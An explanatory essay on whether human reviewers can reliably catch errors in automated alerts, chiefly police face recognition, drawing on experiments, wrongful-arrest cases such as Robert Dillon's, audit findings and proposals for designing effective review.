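Investigators often see information about a candidate besides the confidence score. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a picture of a robber and three candidates, none of whom was the robber. In one task, the experimenters shuffled confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 among the candidates. Participants thought the candidate with the highest score looked most like the robber, but they were no more likely to pick him. In the other task, they read that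 one candidate had committed similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the military. Of the 84 people who picked somebody, 51.2% chose the candidate who had committed similar crimes.

Surprisingly, 26.2% chose the man who had been in prison at the time of the crime. Most participants failed a check on what they had seen, so many may not have read the details. The first task used white faces and the second used Black faces, so the experiment can't establish that a criminal record sways people more than a number does. It does suggest that the word "prison" may count against a man even when it shows he couldn't have committed the crime.

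The arrangement of the candidates matters too. Italy's police face-recognition system always returns 50 faces and leaves the decision to an operator. Naser, Tessitore and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, imitated this system with 180 untrained people, who studied a face for five seconds and then looked for it in a list. When the face wasn't in the list, people made fewer false identifications if they saw several candidates at once than if they saw them singly or four at a time. Research on eyewitnesses has generally found the opposite, so police probably shouldn't copy the rules for identity parades without first testing them on lists produced by software.

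### Professionals with a biased adviser

Most of these participants were amateurs with little at stake. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, instead studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system, which discriminated in some cases and was programmed to be fair in others. The researchers then discussed the results with volunteers from the experiment in interviews and workshops.

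The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, according to the European Commission's summary. An earlier account by the EU Policy Lab (2024) found that they largely ignored the advice. However often a reviewer disagrees with a system, their approval adds no information about whether a recommendation is good if they approve the same share of bad recommendations as of good ones.

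Discrimination is hard to see in a single file. It may become visible only when someone compares the decisions on hundreds of men and women, which an overseer who reviews one case at a time never does.

Participants in a University of Washington experiment deferred to the machine more. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they chose three of five job candidates, first without help and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. Their choices tended to follow the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so their files gave participants no reason to object. Reviewers did not reliably correct the machine in either experiment, though those in Europe mostly disregarded it and those in Washington mostly followed it.

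### From the laboratory to the street

The best early evidence from real deployments is the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* by Fussey and Murray (2019) of the University of Essex. They observed six of the trials and analysed 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

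Nobody established the identities of the 16 people whose alerts the operators rejected. If all 16 rejections were correct, the operators caught 16 of 30 wrong alerts, excluding the four people lost in the crowd, and their approval about doubled the odds that an alert was right. If some of the 16 were on the watchlist, the operators did worse.

| Reviewer | Right matches passed | Wrong matches passed | Approval multiplies the odds by |
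|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed reviewer | 95% | 20% | 4.75 |
| Sydney passport officers, 2014 | 94% | 14% | 6.7 |
| Maryland volunteers, no label | 70% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Maryland volunteers, label "same person" | 72% | 25% | 2.9 |
| London operators, 2019, at best | 100% | 47% | 2.1 |

These groups saw different faces, so the table doesn't rank their skill. The Sydney impostors came from a handful of students, while in London the software had searched a crowd for people who resembled somebody on the list. The London operators also had only moments to decide. But only the London row comes from real police work, and its figure is far below the one assumed for the reviewer.

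Recent police figures look much better. In the Croydon pilot, from October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police made 173 arrests in 24 operations, with one false alert. The Western Australian Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* reports 100 deployments at 43 locations between June and October 2026, which led to 122 arrests. Officers checked every alert before acting, considering the similarity score, how alike the images were and conditions such as lighting. Under the force's rules, an alert alone is not grounds for an arrest.

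At least 14 of the 42 alerts in the Essex study were wrong, compared with nine of 292 in Western Australia. Better software and a cautious threshold probably explain much of that improvement, so the figures don't show that reviewers have improved. In Croydon, the on-screen check didn't stop officers from approaching the one person wrongly flagged, and they discovered the mistake when they spoke to that person. Across London in 2024–25, officers left four of the ten wrongly flagged people alone, so some on-screen checks may have worked.

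A count of false alerts also leaves out the wanted people whom the system failed to flag, so neither force can tell from its totals how many it missed. In Western Australia nobody can find out afterwards either, because the system immediately deletes the data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. The deletion protects privacy, but it also means police have to measure misses in advance, for instance by adding volunteers to the watchlist and sending them past the camera.

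Both forces' summaries also omit how many alerts operators dismissed and how many of those were correct, so readers can't use them to judge the operators. If an operator dismisses a correct alert, the wanted person walks on and nobody learns of the error.

A correct match can still lead to an arrest that ends without a charge or caution. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that live face recognition had led to 249 arrests in the borough since the start of 2024, of which 193, or 77.5%, had ended in a charge or caution. In the other 56 cases, the camera may have found the person police wanted, who then turned out to be innocent or whom prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge. Some cases may also have been unfinished. The figures therefore don't support the news site's conclusion that the cameras had not identified a criminal in almost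 a quarter of cases. But the 56 people were all arrested, and a count of false alerts need not include any of them.

Both forces are also reporting on themselves. The evaluation after the Western Australian trial is internal, whereas in 2019 the researchers from Essex stood beside the operators and counted the alerts that the operators rejected.

### When a reviewer adds information

A reviewer's usefulness depends on how well he handles the mistakes the machine makes. A reviewer who easily tells ordinary lookalikes apart may do badly with the few that have already fooled the software. Mueller and colleagues found that people's similarity ratings partly agreed with the system's, with a correlation of about 0.5 for photographs of the same person. A human can be very useful where the two differ. For example, software sometimes matches a man with a woman, and almost any reviewer will reject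 that at a glance. Identical twins, however, are likely to fool both the software and the reviewer.

Skill helps, and individuals differ widely, which suggests that an employer should test reviewers before hiring them and not rely on their years of service. White and colleagues recommended this in both of their studies. Examiners have the greatest advantage over novices when they can look for longer and the pictures are good, but an operator watching a live feed may have neither. Most people gain little from a few extra seconds with the same two faces.

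Evidence from outside the pictures can be much more useful for checking a match. A prison record showing that the suspect was in a cell during the robbery rules him out, however much he looks like the robber. A previous conviction is far weaker evidence than it may seem, because a search of custody photographs mostly returns people the police have arrested before. The conviction may be why the suspect is in the database, so an investigator who treats it as confirmation of the match is partly counting the same fact twice.

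A street stop works as a check because an officer who asks for a name and date of birth learns something the camera couldn't record. That seems to have been enough in Croydon, where the person soon went on their way. The photograph on a driving licence is a less certain test, because the officer must again match an unfamiliar face, and the passport officers in Sydney rejected 6% of genuine matches.

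## Cases in which alerts were acted on without a proper check

On 26 August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon at his home in Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. Face recognition software had identified him as a lookalike. Dillon lives more than 300 miles from the restaurant and says he had never been to the town. Prosecutors dropped the charge two months after his arrest.

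Dillon is now suing the city, two officers and the sheriff of Jacksonville. The fullest account of the case is the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, filed for him in July. It gives only his side, and on several points his lawyers state beliefs they can't yet document. But it follows the alert through all five stages, from capture to arrest, which press reports rarely do.

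### How the police reached Robert Dillon

The problems began with the image. The restaurant had video of the man, but an officer photographed the computer screen with his phone. The photographs show a face partly in shadow and turned to one side, and Dillon's lawyers believe that these photographs were used in the search.

A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office then ran the face-matching search. His office has access to FACES, a system that held over 38.5 million images in 2022. The images included driving licence photographs, so a search can return people with no criminal record.

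The alert was an email. According to the investigator's notes, the sergeant reported that the man was "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The 93% was a similarity score, not the probability that the man was Dillon. There is no sign that the investigator asked how many other candidates the search had returned, or how they scored.

He did check some things. He phoned Dillon the same afternoon, later asked for a search of number plate readers, and had a colleague show a photo lineup to the restaurant's manager. The call and the plate search both suggested that Dillon was the wrong person, but according to the ACLU, the judge who signed the warrant didn't hear about either.

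| What the investigator knew, according to the complaint | What he put in the warrant application |
|---|---|
| The sheriff's office had reported a "93% match" | The "93% match" |
| The manager picked Dillon's photograph | Her choice, as agreeing with the software |
| She was busy that night and did not hear everything the man said to the girl | That her description of the man resembled the girl's |
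| She had seen the man several times before and called him a regular | Nothing |
| Dillon lived more than 300 miles away | Nothing |
| Dillon denied everything and described a scar from his hairline to his nose | Nothing |
| Plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county that day, the day before or the day after | Nothing |

None of this proves innocence by itself, because Dillon could have borrowed a car and plate readers miss vehicles. But someone who lives 300 miles from a restaurant is very unlikely to be a regular there.

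Better checks were available too. The man seems to have ordered through an app or online, which would have linked his meal to a phone number, an email address or a payment card. Older footage might have shown him on an earlier visit and from a better angle. The lawyers believe the investigator asked for neither the order records nor the older footage, and they say nobody showed the girl any photographs. He probably wasn't short of time, because the case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, the day he requested the warrant.

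His force did have a written policy. Under it, officers were to treat face recognition results as leads and to act on "the agency's own identity determination", but the policy did not define what that required. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could conclude from this that a lineup was enough.

Dillon spent a night in custody. He borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck to get out. He couldn't work for about a month, during the most profitable part of the stone crab season, and fell behind on his rent. Clearing the arrest from his record took nearly a year. His booking photograph stayed on the county's website until a television reporter intervened, and other websites kept their copies. People still ask him about the accusation in public.

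Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest* reports the police position that face recognition wasn't the only ground for the arrest, because two witnesses had picked Dillon out. The complaint mentions only one, the manager. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably kick anyone out of his office who offered him a face recognition hit as probable cause, the level of suspicion US police need for an arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to go ahead was the prosecutors'. The deputy who made the arrest told Dillon that "it's all Jacksonville". Five people or offices handled the case between the search and the arrest, and each could assume that another had checked the match.

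### Why the lineup added so little

The manager wrote that she was "100%" sure, but her choice depended on the alert and so did not independently corroborate it. The software had searched for a face resembling the man on the video and found Dillon's. Police then put his photograph among five others, which officers normally choose because they resemble the suspect. An innocent lookalike will usually resemble the real culprit more closely than the other five do, so an honest witness will tend to pick him.

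A lineup is weaker evidence when software chose the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and picks somebody half the time when the culprit isn't among the six people in the lineup. If police suspect an innocent man because of an anonymous tip, he should receive about a sixth of those mistaken picks, so the witness picks him about 8% of the time. Her picking the suspect therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 7.2. If software chose an innocent man for his resemblance, he might receive four fifths of the mistaken picks, so the witness picks him 40% of the time, and her pick multiplies the odds by only 1.5. If the odds were even before the lineup, her pick raises the probability of guilt to 88% after the tip, but only to 60% after the software match.

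The judge in Dillon's case read that the manager had picked "the same subject identified by Sergeant Walters using facial recognition technology". That sounds like two separate pieces of evidence to a reader who doesn't know how the police built the lineup. According to the ACLU, witnesses picked the wrong person from such a lineup in more than half of the 15 known US cases of wrongful arrest after a face recognition search.

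### More wrongful arrests

A year and a half after the incident at the McDonald's, a man told the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office that he had paid $30,000 for a car in a supermarket car park without knowing it was stolen. The seller had shown him a fake Georgia identity card, Atlanta Black Star reports. Investigators ran a face search on surveillance footage, which led them to Jalil Richardson of Charlotte, North Carolina. The buyer then picked Richardson from a lineup.

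Richardson's timecards showed that he had been at work nearly 400 miles away. He spent 33 days in jail in Charlotte and 50 in Jacksonville before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. His wife recalls an officer citing an "85%" match to explain the charge. She said the family lost its home and car and he lost his job. The San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man* adds that he lost custody of two of his children. As far as these reports show, the lineup was the only check on the match before the police sought a warrant, although a call to his employer might have prevented the arrest and these losses.

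The third Jacksonville case began with an undercover operation against people who solicit children online. Webster-Bass (2026), in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, reports that a deputy relied on face recognition without fully investigating, then arrested and interrogated an innocent father of two, whom the article calls Nick. Prosecutors left her off their list of officers whose credibility in court is doubtful because she had not acted dishonestly. A spokesman said the list is generally for dishonesty or an arrest, not for mistakes. The case cost Nick $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the police to expunge the record, but Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, shows a police report that still existed after the order.

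Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had Angela Lipps arrested at her home in Tennessee in July 2025. She too was the wrong person. Her bank records eventually showed that she was in Tennessee during the bank frauds under investigation, and police could have asked for those records before they asked for her arrest. She spent 108 days in jail, according to a headline from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, a post on a legal blog that is critical of the police, claims that nobody checked in all those months whether she was the suspect. That is only an accusation, but the length of her detention makes it plausible. Even a check after the arrest would have spared her most of those days.

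The same blog reports that in September 2023 the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, handcuffed a man its cameras had misidentified as a trespasser, and called the police. He showed the officers his identity card, but according to the blog they believed the software instead.

### What inspectors and auditors found

A few arrests can't show how common such failures are. In November 2026, Britain's police inspectorate, HMICFRS, published a report on retrospective face recognition across police forces and the National Crime Agency. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), the inspectors counted 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match.

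That makes about 216,000 searches in which somebody had a face to accept or reject. The figure doesn't show how many of the faces belonged to the right person. Cheshire's team named a suspect in only about one case in seven. If the whole country were like Cheshire, which nobody has shown, reviewers would have to reject every candidate in about four out of five of the searches that returned any.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes inspectors' findings on police use of retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". Police use "intelligence" for information that justifies further enquiries but doesn't prove anything. The inspectors also found that other investigators knew this but made too few enquiries before acting on a possible match.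 In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

The inspectors also found that, earlier in the process, users had uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, and forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. A person whose photograph should no longer be in the database can therefore still come up as a candidate. CaraComp adds that police don't always log their searches, and without a log a wrongly suspected person may never find out how the police identified him. Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for Britain's police chiefs, replied that the police remained committed to using it responsibly.

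The National Physical Laboratory's tests of the software behind the Police National Database led to the inspection. The government published the results in December 2025. At a threshold of 0.80, searches for people who weren't in the database returned somebody else 5.5% of the time for Black subjects and 4.0% for Asian subjects, compared with 0.04% for white subjects. The official *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* acknowledges the bias but also records that the police are confident that training and established procedures protect the public from it.

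That confidence now looks misplaced, since the inspectors found gaps in those procedures. Even if reviewers rejected four-fifths of the wrong candidates from every group, Black people would suffer the remaining errors as disproportionately as before. To close the gap, reviewers would have to be better at rejecting wrong candidates from the groups for which the software makes the most mistakes, and no police force has published evidence that its reviewers are.

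The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only the week before the test results came out. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing nobody had told the office earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

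New York City's Department of Investigation examined the police department's facial recognition searches and made 17 recommendations. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), the police department's Intelligence Division ran about 26,000 searches in 2025, about a third of them without a supervisor's review. Supervisors reviewed the rest, and analysts may have compared the faces even in searches that no supervisor reviewed, so the article's headline is wrong to call all 26,000 "unchecked". The audit didn't link the searches to any particular wrongful arrest.

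Investigators reportedly searched with photographs of well-known people who resembled the person they were looking for, against department policy. The software then ranks people by their likeness to the celebrity, so a reviewer who compares the candidates with that photograph can't establish who committed the crime, however careful the comparison.

### A gun, a benefits system and a war

Review can also fail in systems that don't match faces. In October 2025, software connected to the cameras at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a gun. The school district's security staff looked at the alert, saw no weapon and cancelled it. The principal didn't realise it had been cancelled. As she explained in a letter to families, she reported the alert to the officer stationed at the school, who called the local precinct for help. Police handcuffed and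 searched the 16-year-old, who said they had pointed guns at him.

The reviewers checked the alert and cancelled it within minutes, but the cancellation went out separately from the alert, which still reached the police.

Michigan's unemployment agency had far more time to check. From October 2013 to August 2015, its software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and could classify a discrepancy as fraud without human review. It sent people questionnaires, often to online accounts they no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The penalty was four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

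The agency later reviewed these decisions. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong. Of another 22,589 in which a person had played some part, 44% were wrong. Human involvement may have reduced errors, although staff may also have received different kinds of cases. A process in which 44% of fraud findings are wrong is indefensible, whether or not a person is involved. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to people it had wrongly accused, but repayment can't undo a bankruptcy that the penalty caused.

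The shortest reported checks come from Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who described Lavender, a system that marked Palestinian men as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure the target was male. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

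The Israeli army denied this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants, that the tool is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target. The officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders can't inspect the records that would settle the matter.

If the officers' account is right, such a check would catch very few mistakes. It would rule out a woman using a militant's phone, but not his brother, a neighbour or a man with a similar name, who are the people such a system seems most likely to confuse with him.

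### Three kinds of failure

No one reviewed Michigan's automatic findings. This is the easiest failure to discover, because an outsider only has to ask who approved a decision.

A reviewer's lack of independent evidence is much harder to spot. Richardson's case had an officer and a witness, and in the Gaza targeting approvals, according to the officers, a human made the decision every time, so on paper both look like proper reviews. Such reviews can even do harm, because the next person in the chain may lean towards the verdict already given, as the volunteers in Maryland did.

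In Baltimore County, reviewers correctly rejected an alert, but the rejection didn't reach the people who acted on it. In the test for when a review is worthwhile, a rejection counts towards d, the share of wrong alerts caught, only if it arrives in time. If a team recognises 80% of false gun alerts but its cancellations reach the police in time in only half of those cases, d is 0.4.

Dillon's case combines two of these. The manager's lineup was a review without independent evidence. The plate search was independent, and the investigator received its result, but the judge, who had the authority to refuse the warrant, never saw it. If the ACLU's account is accurate, the police had much of the evidence a careful reviewer would have needed, but the judge, the only reviewer outside the police and the prosecution, had to decide without it.

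The length of the check had little to do with whether it reached the right answer. The officers in Gaza described checks of 20 seconds, but the investigator in Jacksonville Beach had more than seven months and still got the answer wrong. The security staff in Baltimore County got it right in minutes.

### What nobody counts

The known arrests are certainly too few. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* puts them at over a dozen, and the ACLU counts 15, but many surface late. The complaint lists these six among those that became public after Dillon's arrest:

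| Person and place | Arrest | First public report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevis Williams, New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 months |
| Beau Burgess, Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, for Fargo police | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 months |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 months |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 3 years 5 months |
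| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, for Maryland police | June 2021 | April 2026 | 4 years 10 months |

Other wrongful arrests from 2025 and 2026 are probably still unreported, so a low count for those years would not be evidence of improvement.

Some mistakes may never be discovered. In 2015, Jacksonville detectives ran a poor photograph of a man selling $50 of crack cocaine through FACES. The software rated its result as low-confidence, but an analyst sent officers Willie Allen Lynch's picture and criminal history and named him as the likely seller. Lynch maintained that the match was false. According to the ACLU, the court denied him the material he needed to challenge it, so the case can't establish whether the software was right.

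Successful reviews are missing as well, because nobody writes an article when an operator correctly rejects every candidate on a list. Nobody publishes a national total of US searches either. Fifteen wrongful arrests in 50,000 searches would be a rate 100 times higher than fifteen in five million. New York's Intelligence Division alone ran about 26,000 searches in a year. Calculating an error rate for arrests would require police to record every search, every candidate that a reviewer rejected and what eventually happened to everyone they arrested.

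The cases that become public are also unusual because the suspects had alibis that could prove the mistake. Dillon lived 300 miles away, Richardson had timecards, and Lipps had bank records from another state. This is partly why anyone knows about their cases. A man who looks like the thief, lives two streets from the shop and was at home alone that evening has no such record. Calling his employer would not settle the question, and he may never be able to prove that the police have the wrong man.

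## How to build a check that can stop a wrong action

A man who was at home alone on the evening of the theft can't clear himself, so the check must be able to stop his arrest because the evidence against him is weak, even if nothing turns up in his favour.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, sets out four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The reviewer needs the relevant information, a way to override the system, the freedom to do so, and intentions that suit the job. A reviewer who meets all four conditions can still fail if the review process is badly designed, and much of that process has to be settled before any alert arrives.

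### Sort the actions and make "no" the default

An organisation that puts every alert through the same check spends too much of its reviewers' time on file notes and too little on arrests. It should list the actions an alert can lead to and rank them by how much harm would remain after a mistake was corrected. A quick look is then enough for a provisional measure, but an arrest should wait for the full check. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, similarly asks organisations in its *Human review* audit criteria to assess regularly where a review is most useful.

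The ranking stops working when one organization sends an alert to another. One police force may treat a match as background information, and another that receives a copy may make an arrest based on it. Anyone who shares a match therefore has to include any limits on what people may do with it.

An automated system should take no irreversible action until somebody approves it, so that an unread message or an absent reviewer never counts as approval. Michigan's software did the opposite when it treated an unanswered questionnaire as grounds for finding fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article on why lawmakers put people into automated systems, recommends the engineering practice of giving a machine a safe way to fail, such as stopping or returning home. For an arrest, the safe failure is that the suspect stays free. Where waiting does lasting harm,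 as with a gun alert, the designers need to choose a temporary measure in advance.

### Let the reviewer look before the machine answers

Volunteers in Maryland accepted weaker resemblances as matches when they saw the label "same person". *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found a similar shift with AI recommendations, which made people readier to say yes but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling them apart, but their knowledge did not affect how much evidence they needed before saying yes. Hiring experts may therefore not remove the bias toward yes.

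The usual remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which it reduced over-reliance. The EDPS reports that some radiologists already work this way.

Hiding the machine's answer from the reviewer is awkward in a retrospective face search, because the list of candidates is itself that answer. The software can still hide the scores, shuffle the faces and add a few that it rated as poor matches. The reviewer can also write down the features visible in the still before opening the list. Robert Dillon told the investigator about a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A reviewer who had already noted that the forehead in the still was unmarked would find the scar hard to dismiss, whereas one who started from Dillon's photograph might decide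 that a shadow hid it.

A reviewer's first answer doesn't protect anybody if the reviewer abandons it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong suggestion overturned a correct first judgement. The AI's estimate influenced the final one almost as much as the expert's own earlier estimate did. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The first answer should therefore stay on the record, and a reviewer should need a better reason than the software's score to change "different" to "same".

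There is seldom time for any of this in live face recognition, so the check has to rely mostly on the officer's questions on the street.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

A second reviewer should catch some of what the first one misses. The EDPS calls this the four-eyes principle and describes two versions. In the sequential version, the second reviewer confirms or challenges the first one's verdict. In the parallel version, both judge without knowing each other's answer.

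The EDPS considers the sequential version well suited to decisions that allow time for reflection. For face matches this seems wrong, or at least risky, because the Maryland volunteers leaned towards a supposed human's answer as much as towards a computer's. Cheshire's practice, in which two examiners work separately and then discuss what they found, is better. They should record their verdicts before they talk, or the more senior examiner's view may prevail.

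Even separate reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula, which holds for any two checkers. If the first wrongly accepts a share p₁ of false cases and the second a share p₂, then:

share that both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together, which is possible only when their error rates are equal. With error rates of 10% and 5%, two independent reviewers would both accept 0.5% of false cases. That share can rise to 5% if the weaker reviewer also makes every error the stronger one makes, and the weaker reviewer then catches nothing the stronger one misses.

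The next table applies the formula to the earlier watchlist example, in which 47% of alerts were right before review. Each of the two reviewers passes 20% of wrong alerts and 95% of right ones, and an alert is kept only if both pass it. The correlation is the same for right and wrong alerts.

| Reviewers | Wrong alerts that survive | Right alerts that survive | Surviving alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
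| One | 20% | 95% | 81% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 4% | 90% | 95% |
| Two, correlation 0.3 | 9% | 92% | 90% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 12% | 93% | 87% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 20% | 95% | 81% |

The true correlation between police reviewers' errors is unknown, but it is unlikely to be near zero. Both reviewers look at the same blurred still, and the software has picked out the stranger they are most likely to mistake for the person in it.

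Giving the two reviewers different material would help more. One could compare the faces while the other, without seeing them, finds out where the suspect was. Adding a second reviewer can also do harm if each relies on the other to be careful, as the people who handled Dillon's case may have done.

### Demand evidence that doesn't depend on the face

Corroboration helps prevent a lookalike from being misidentified, the error that face comparison is worst at catching. The argument for it here relies on arithmetic because experiments rarely let reviewers investigate anything.

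Suppose, using invented numbers, that a match is 81% likely to be right after one review. The right man would have used his travel card at the station beside the shop half the time, while a lookalike from elsewhere in the city would have done so one time in 200. If the police find such a record, the odds that the match is right rise a hundredfold and the probability reaches 99.8%. A second reviewer whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's would have multiplied the odds by only 1.6. If the police search and find no record, the probability falls to about 68%. A failed search for corroboration therefore has to count against the match, which helps a man who has no alibi.

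The requirement fails if the supposed corroboration comes from the alert, as it did in Dillon's lineup, or if investigators look only for evidence that confirms the match. Checking an innocent man's travel records also intrudes on his privacy. That is still much better than arresting him, but it is a reason to begin with the less intrusive enquiries.

### Time and authority to refuse

A reviewer may see the mistake and approve the action anyway. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used software to sort job seekers into three groups that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override the software, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had too many cases and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated demands to welfare claimants, targets rewarded staff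 for the number of notices they sent, and many went out without a proper review.

Crootof and colleagues describe a subtler pressure on American doctors who must consult a score for the risk of opioid misuse. The company that makes the score insists that it doesn't replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. A police reviewer would be in a similar position if the force punished her for letting a suspect go but never for approving a wrong match.

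The ICO's criteria include manageable caseloads, enough resources, and reviewers who are independent and can influence senior decisions. These are sensible but hard to check from a job description. A more revealing test is whether any reviewer has refused an arrest that a senior officer wanted, and what happened to that reviewer afterwards.

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form and a supervisor's signature, reviewers will approve more often. Some agencies have policies that create this imbalance by requiring a written justification for every override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists a fairer rule among the known remedies, requiring reviewers to give a reason whether they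 agree or disagree.

### Cancellations, reasons and appeals

A correct rejection prevents a wrong action only if it reaches the person who is about to act. In Baltimore County it didn't, and a student was handcuffed. The alert and the verdict should therefore be a single record that everyone opens in the same place. A patrol should receive nothing marked for action until the reviewer approves it. If an alert is later cancelled, everyone who received it should be sent the cancellation and have to acknowledge it.

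Even a shared display can fail. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. Crootof and colleagues note that a screen on the bridge showed which station was steering, but in text so small that neither helmsman noticed that the wrong station had control. A cancelled alert should look so different from a live one that an officer in a moving car can tell them apart.

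Written reasons let a supervisor or a court find a mistake that the reviewer missed. "The faces match" is a weak reason because it repeats the conclusion. A useful entry lists the features compared, any independent evidence and anything that counts against the conclusion. Reviewers can invent reasons after the decision, so the software should record the time of each entry and keep earlier versions.

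The person identified often knows something that no reviewer does. The EDPS recommends clear appeal channels and wants organisations to use complaints to find patterns of error. An appeal that begins after an arrest comes too late to prevent the harm, though it may shorten the time in jail. Advance notice may let a guilty suspect flee, so the police can delay it, but they shouldn't omit it, and they should never treat a suspect's silence as an admission.

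### How to measure a review

An agreement rate is the easiest thing to count and nearly useless by itself. An external audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS thinks this raises questions about how independent their judgement was, and it does, but it can't answer them. Suppose that 950 of 1,000 alerts are right. Two reviewers each reject 50:

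| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer, rejecting at random |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong alerts rejected, out of 50 | 50 | 2 or 3 |
| Right alerts rejected, out of 950 | 0 | 47 or 48 |

Neither a high agreement rate nor a high rejection rate proves how well reviewers are checking alerts. About 1 in 200 of the Metropolitan Police's live alerts is wrong, so a perfect reviewer would agree with about 99.5% of them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites several experiments in which people's overrides tended to make decisions worse. A quota of overrides would encourage reviewers to reject correct matches.

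Telling the two reviewers apart requires cases with known answers. Airports already use such cases in Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tells screeners at once whether they caught the item. A police force could do the same with pairs of faces whose identities it knows. It could then measure d, the share of wrong matches that a reviewer rejects, and m, the share of right matches that the reviewer rejects. The test must include both right and wrong matches, because a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score on wrong matches alone.

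The planted lookalikes have to be people the software scored highly, or the test will be too easy. There also have to be enough of them to estimate d precisely. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 has an estimated d of 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to 74% to 85%. A small force would need months to plant 200 lookalikes.

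Planted cases may make reviewers look harder because they see false matches more often. Their test scores may then overstate how carefully they will work if the police force stops the tests, which is a good reason to keep testing. The software has to close each planted case as soon as the reviewer answers, so that no patrol goes looking for a volunteer.

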